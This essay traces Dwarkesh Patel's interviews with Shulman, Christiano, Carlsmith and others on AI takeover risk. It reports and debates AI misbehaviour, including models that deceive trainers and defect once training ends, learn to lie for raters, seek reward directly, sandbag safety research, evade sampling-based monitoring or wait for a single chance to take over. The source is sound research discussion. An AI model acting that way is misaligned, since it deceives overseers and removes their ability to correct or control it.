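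One of the disappointed listeners thought Yudkowsky does better in long interviews, where he has time to find analogies that suit the interviewer. Patel's recording supports this. Yudkowsky's lottery comparison comes after two and a half hours. Patel doesn't concede the point about designed minds until 2:42:19, or the one about spruce trees until 3:19:09. An interview of ordinary length would have ended well before any of these.

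## How did Patel pursue the same questions with later guests?

In June 2023, two months after the Yudkowsky episode, Patel published an even longer conversation with Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel says that they talked for eight hours and that no part of his own worldview is the same afterwards. He interviewed Paul Christiano that October and Joe Carlsmith in August 2024. All three guests took the danger of an AI takeover seriously, but Shulman and Carlsmith told him they were far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

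When Patel asked for a number, Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day (part 2, 1:13:57). He remembered Yudkowsky's figure as 95% to 98% or more (part 1, 2:42:59). Patel, who had spent four hours telling Yudkowsky that he was too gloomy, said he was surprised that Shulman wasn't gloomier (part 2, 1:14:35).

### Does good behaviour show good motives?

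Patel put this question most plainly to Carlsmith, asking what would have to happen for a later system to do something like turn the galaxy into paperclips, given that GPT-4 can explain why that would be bad (0:00:00). Carlsmith answered that he uses "a model's values" to mean whatever determines which plans it pursues (0:00:37). He thinks a model's words are weak evidence about how it would choose, because developers can train it to say almost anything. Developers also can't test the choice they care about most, because that would mean giving the model a real chance to take over (0:05:44).

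Patel suggested training the model to turn down fake chances, much as a child who learns not to hit his siblings doesn't grow up to shoot strangers (0:06:51). Carlsmith asked him to imagine waking up to find Nazi children training him to be a good Nazi (0:07:24). He would understand their rulebook perfectly without agreeing with it. If they offered him an obviously fake opportunity to defect to the Allies, they would learn very little from his refusal.

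Patel objected that the adult in this story is clever and has his own values before the training begins. A model starts out stupider than its trainers, he said, like a toddler whom the children bully as he grows up, and in that position "I might end up a Nazi" (0:08:36). He could have used this reply when Yudkowsky told the story of his Orthodox upbringing. Carlsmith granted a good deal of the objection and said much of the hope should be that no AI ever becomes sophisticated while it already has very different values (0:09:24). Neither man could say whether a model's motives settle before it is clever enough to hide them, which this hope depends on.

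Shulman had explained to Patel how training might produce the wrong motive even if developers wanted only honesty (part 1, 2:14:03). Raters sometimes mark a true answer as wrong because they dislike it or misunderstand the problem. A model that lies whenever raters would prefer the lie then scores higher than an honest one, so training reinforces that behaviour, just as it can reinforce flattery.

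Yudkowsky would agree with all of that. Shulman is more hopeful because he thinks deception is hard to sustain (part 2, 1:42:49). Someone who lies about his motives has to keep inventing what he was thinking at each moment, while an honest person can just remember. Shulman thinks this is one reason humans evolved some real reluctance to exploit each other, since the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. Trainers could apply much more such pressure by building situations in which a dishonest model is likely to give itself away. The small size of the genome, which Yudkowsky and Soares later stressed, weakens the comparison between evolution and gradient descent.

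Shulman also draws a more hopeful lesson from the evolution analogy (part 1, 2:22:47, 2:25:56). Yudkowsky takes human motives as a warning that training misses its target, but Shulman argues that a miss is sometimes desirable. The brain learns from rewards, so the behaviour that would score best is to stimulate the reward system directly and ignore the world. Some people like that idea, but plenty don't, and want their children to be safe rather than just to feel that they are. An AI that stayed honest when it could lie, hack its servers and give itself a perfect score would be missing its target in the same welcome way. Shulman thinks experiments could show which kinds of training produce which kinds of miss.

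He thinks trainers could get good results even by checking a small random sample of what AI systems do (part 1, 2:39:20). Criminals can ignore a police force that catches one crime in a million, but every output that people check changes the next version of the model. Sampling works well against common faults. If 1% of outputs are bad, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some, but if one in a million is bad, the chance of finding any is about 0.1%. Sampling is nearly useless against a system that waits for a single good opportunity. Shulman concedes that a model that lies only when it is absolutely sure it can get away with it would be very hard to tell from an honest one (part 1, 2:19:47).

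Christiano, who did much to develop RLHF, told Patel that it fixes some "very dumb alignment failures" but not most of the ones that worry people (1:57:46). He described two routes to disaster (0:56:31). A model might learn to work out what earns a high reward in any new setting, and then try to seize control of whatever provides the reward. Or it might pursue an unrelated goal and behave well only while it thinks it is in training. OpenAI's agents looked a little like the first case in 2026, when they put a lot of effort into studying an imagined scorer.

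For the second kind, Christiano proposed an experiment (1:52:42). Researchers would train a model to want as many paperclips as possible over the next five days, teach it exactly how its training works, and then train it to collect apples. A model that still wanted paperclips would have good reason to collect apples for the time being. If it went back to paperclips once it believed the training was over, the apple training would have changed its behaviour but not its goal. Researchers could then test possible remedies on it. If they couldn't produce the deception even in conditions designed to encourage it, that would be some reassurance.

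Christiano's own group, the Alignment Research Center, was working on a more ambitious method (2:04:42). The group aimed to find which facts about a model's internal activity cause its good behaviour, in a form that a computer could check even if no person could follow it. If one of those facts is, in effect, that the model believes it is in training, the computer would raise an alarm when an input made that fact no longer true, even if the model's answer still looked fine. Yudkowsky treats good behaviour as almost worthless evidence. Christiano wanted to make it stronger evidence by learning what produces it, though his group hadn't yet managed this for any model that matters.

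### Can people use an AI they don't trust?

Yudkowsky's main objection to letting AI work on alignment was that people can't even tell which human researchers are right. With Shulman, Patel took that side himself and asked how evaluators would spot a hidden flaw in a plan from a very clever AI (part 2, 1:21:56). Shulman replied that a lot of useful work doesn't require anyone to judge such large questions.

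One of his examples is a computer with no network connection (part 2, 1:30:10). Its owners let an AI use the keyboard and train it to break the computer's security and display a blue banana. If the banana appears, they know their defences failed, even if they can't understand the attack. They could test a lie detector the same way, by training a model to claim that the sky is green and seeing whether it learns to fool the detector. Patel had never given Yudkowsky such a concrete example from alignment.

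The banana's appearance proves that a defence has failed, but its absence is weaker evidence that the defences work, because the AI might have held back. Shulman thinks a model is unlikely to do that consistently while training directly rewards it for succeeding (part 2, 1:22:44). GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research in 2026 casts some doubt on his assumption but doesn't refute it, because Astra may not have been rewarded for those tasks.

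Patel also brought up a communist spy in the Manhattan Project who does good research and passes secrets to Moscow (part 2, 1:28:24). The description fits Klaus Fuchs, whom Patel hadn't mentioned to Yudkowsky. Shulman answered that the spies weren't trying to sabotage the bomb, and that nobody was rewiring their brains a little each time they helped or hindered the project. The second point is stronger, but a careful AI might, like Fuchs, give its supervisors nothing to correct.

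Patel asked how much of Shulman's 75% chance of avoiding a takeover depended on this sort of help. Shulman said that about half came from ordinary work done in advance and the other half from a "genuinely terrifying process at the very end", in which people supervise AI researchers for a few months (part 2, 1:36:17). If the halves are exactly equal, ordinary work is enough in 37.5% of cases, and AI help must succeed in 60% of the rest. If Yudkowsky is right that such help is worthless, Shulman's risk of takeover rises from 25% to 62.5%. That is still well below 95%, so their disagreement about AI help accounts for only part of the gap between them.

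Part of the rest comes from how good Shulman thinks the first systems need to be (part 1, 2:34:58). He says Yudkowsky would be fairly hopeful about working copies of human brains, even though human brains are unreliable, so he thinks an AI about as decent as a sober, ethical person who doesn't want power for himself should be enough. Unaltered copies could watch each small change to the next version. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can get as far as building such an AI, and Shulman agrees that this is the hard part.

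Shulman would also deliberately make the helpers weaker and give many small models separate pieces of the problem (part 2, 1:37:47). Patel wondered whether any number of people with an IQ of 110 could have replaced Einstein. Shulman answered that alignment probably depends more on experiments, and less on rare brilliance, than theoretical physics does (part 2, 1:40:08).

Carlsmith called a similar idea the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems can greatly help with alignment and computer security but can't yet take over (0:11:26). Such an AI may be no cleverer than existing scientists, which was Yudkowsky's objection, but Carlsmith is counting on quantity, a "glut of AI productivity" that people could direct at safety. He thinks people have the tools but would have to try very hard, and that companies may prefer to spend the computing power on their next model.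 He told Patel he wasn't there to say "90% doom" (0:15:05). His doubts about whether people will make the effort sound much like Yudkowsky's, but he doesn't treat failure as the only realistic outcome.

Christiano was fairly optimistic that AI could take over interpretability research if people first found a method that worked and could be split into steps a person could do (2:08:58). He was much less hopeful about another of Patel's ideas, that people might set rules of reasoning strict enough to make a superintelligent AI's conclusions trustworthy even when they couldn't follow every step. He gave ambitious versions of that about a 5% chance (2:53:02). He thought people would do better to examine the AI itself than its arguments. Because they can copy it, rewind it and question it a million times, he thought it more likely than not that they could tell whether it was lying, as long as its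 training hadn't selected it for lying well (2:52:11).

### What would a mind trained on human text want?

Carlsmith gave Patel five kinds of motive that a dangerous AI might have (after 0:24:57):

- something alien, such as a taste for text that is easy to predict
- a drive that was useful during training, such as curiosity, survival or power
- reward itself, if the AI cares about getting it over a long period
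- a distorted version of a human idea, so that it wants to be "shmelpful" instead of helpful
- exactly what its makers wrote down, if their rules turn out badly when a very capable system follows them.

The first kind is close to what Yudkowsky expected. Carlsmith also tentatively guessed that an AI's motives would be partly alien, but at least two of the other kinds start from human ideas. Patel said that the list didn't raise his probability of disaster, because one can always list ways for things to go wrong (0:30:30). That is a fair objection to treating the number of items as evidence, but Carlsmith said he only wanted some hypotheses to work with. He admitted that much of the argument rests on "our ignorance about what those motivations are" (0:31:03). Carlsmith sees that ignorance as a reason to study motives before building very powerful AI, while Yudkowsky sees it as a reason for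 near-certainty of disaster.

Patel still thought that training favours the values and inhibitions found in human writing, and asked whether Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would all end up with rogue systems (0:39:07). Carlsmith said they might, because they use the same techniques, and added that somebody may steal a model (0:39:44). If three companies each had a 20% chance of failure, the chance of all three failing would be less than 1% if the causes were unrelated, but 20% if they shared one mistake.

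Daniel Kokotajlo described a related worry to Luisa Rodriguez, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that a few companies may each run a million copies of their best models, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. He added that nobody currently chooses what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. A human-like range of characters in the training data would then offer little reassurance, since so few of them would end up in charge.

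Christiano gave Patel the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's demand for a goal that leaves room for people. He put the chance that AI would kill humans after taking over at about 50% (1:12:20). Patel gave the standard argument that the AI could use their atoms for something else. Christiano replied that people don't contain many atoms, and that an AI could take nearly all their resources and make them powerless without killing most of them.

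Christiano expects AI motives to be a complicated mess, like human ones. Among 10,000 different wants there might well be a mild preference for not murdering the people who already exist, which would be enough if sparing them took a billionth of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky's reply about the spruce trees doesn't apply to this preference, because no substitute can satisfy a wish not to kill existing people. Whether training would produce such a wish is still a guess, and the hopeful half of Christiano's forecast includes futures in which humans survive but have permanently lost control.

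### What Patel thinks now

In August 2024 Patel told Carlsmith, more firmly than before, that it "doesn't seem that hard" to lock a model into a character that people are comfortable with, and asked what would change later (0:05:24). He thought people should fear AI roughly as they fear nuclear war, as something that could happen, but shouldn't think they were doomed (0:13:41). He also said he was unsure about the main question (0:40:28). His position was close to the one he gave Yudkowsky, but he explained better why training might work.

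He also raised a possibility he had barely touched on in April 2023, that a misaligned AI might be alien in the way humans would be to a monkey that invented them. The monkey would find humans strange, he said, but they make music and fall in love, and don't just pile up useless stone tools (0:44:04). Patel presented this as the best case for people who admire power, so it may not be his own view. Carlsmith warned that humans can be glad they turned out differently from their makers without being glad when their own creations do the same.

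In April 2025 Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario for an explosion in AI ability, and gave about eleven minutes to misalignment. Patel says in *AI 2027* that he "came in skeptical" but learned a great deal by trying his objections on them. Patel's 2025 book, *The Scaling Era*, is an oral history made up largely of extracts from his interviews, so it shows more of his guests' opinions than his own. In July 2025, according to a summary headed *Dwarkesh Patel*, he doubted whether current models had true intelligence, a view compatible with worrying about later ones.

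He has been more definite about how people might lose control. With Carlsmith he wondered whether competition between many AI developers would keep power balanced, even if some of their systems were misaligned (0:34:31). In a conversation with the economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, he says his main worry is that AI systems will play people off against one another. He compares this to the East India Company, which used the competition among Indian provinces to set them against each other until it controlled the country.
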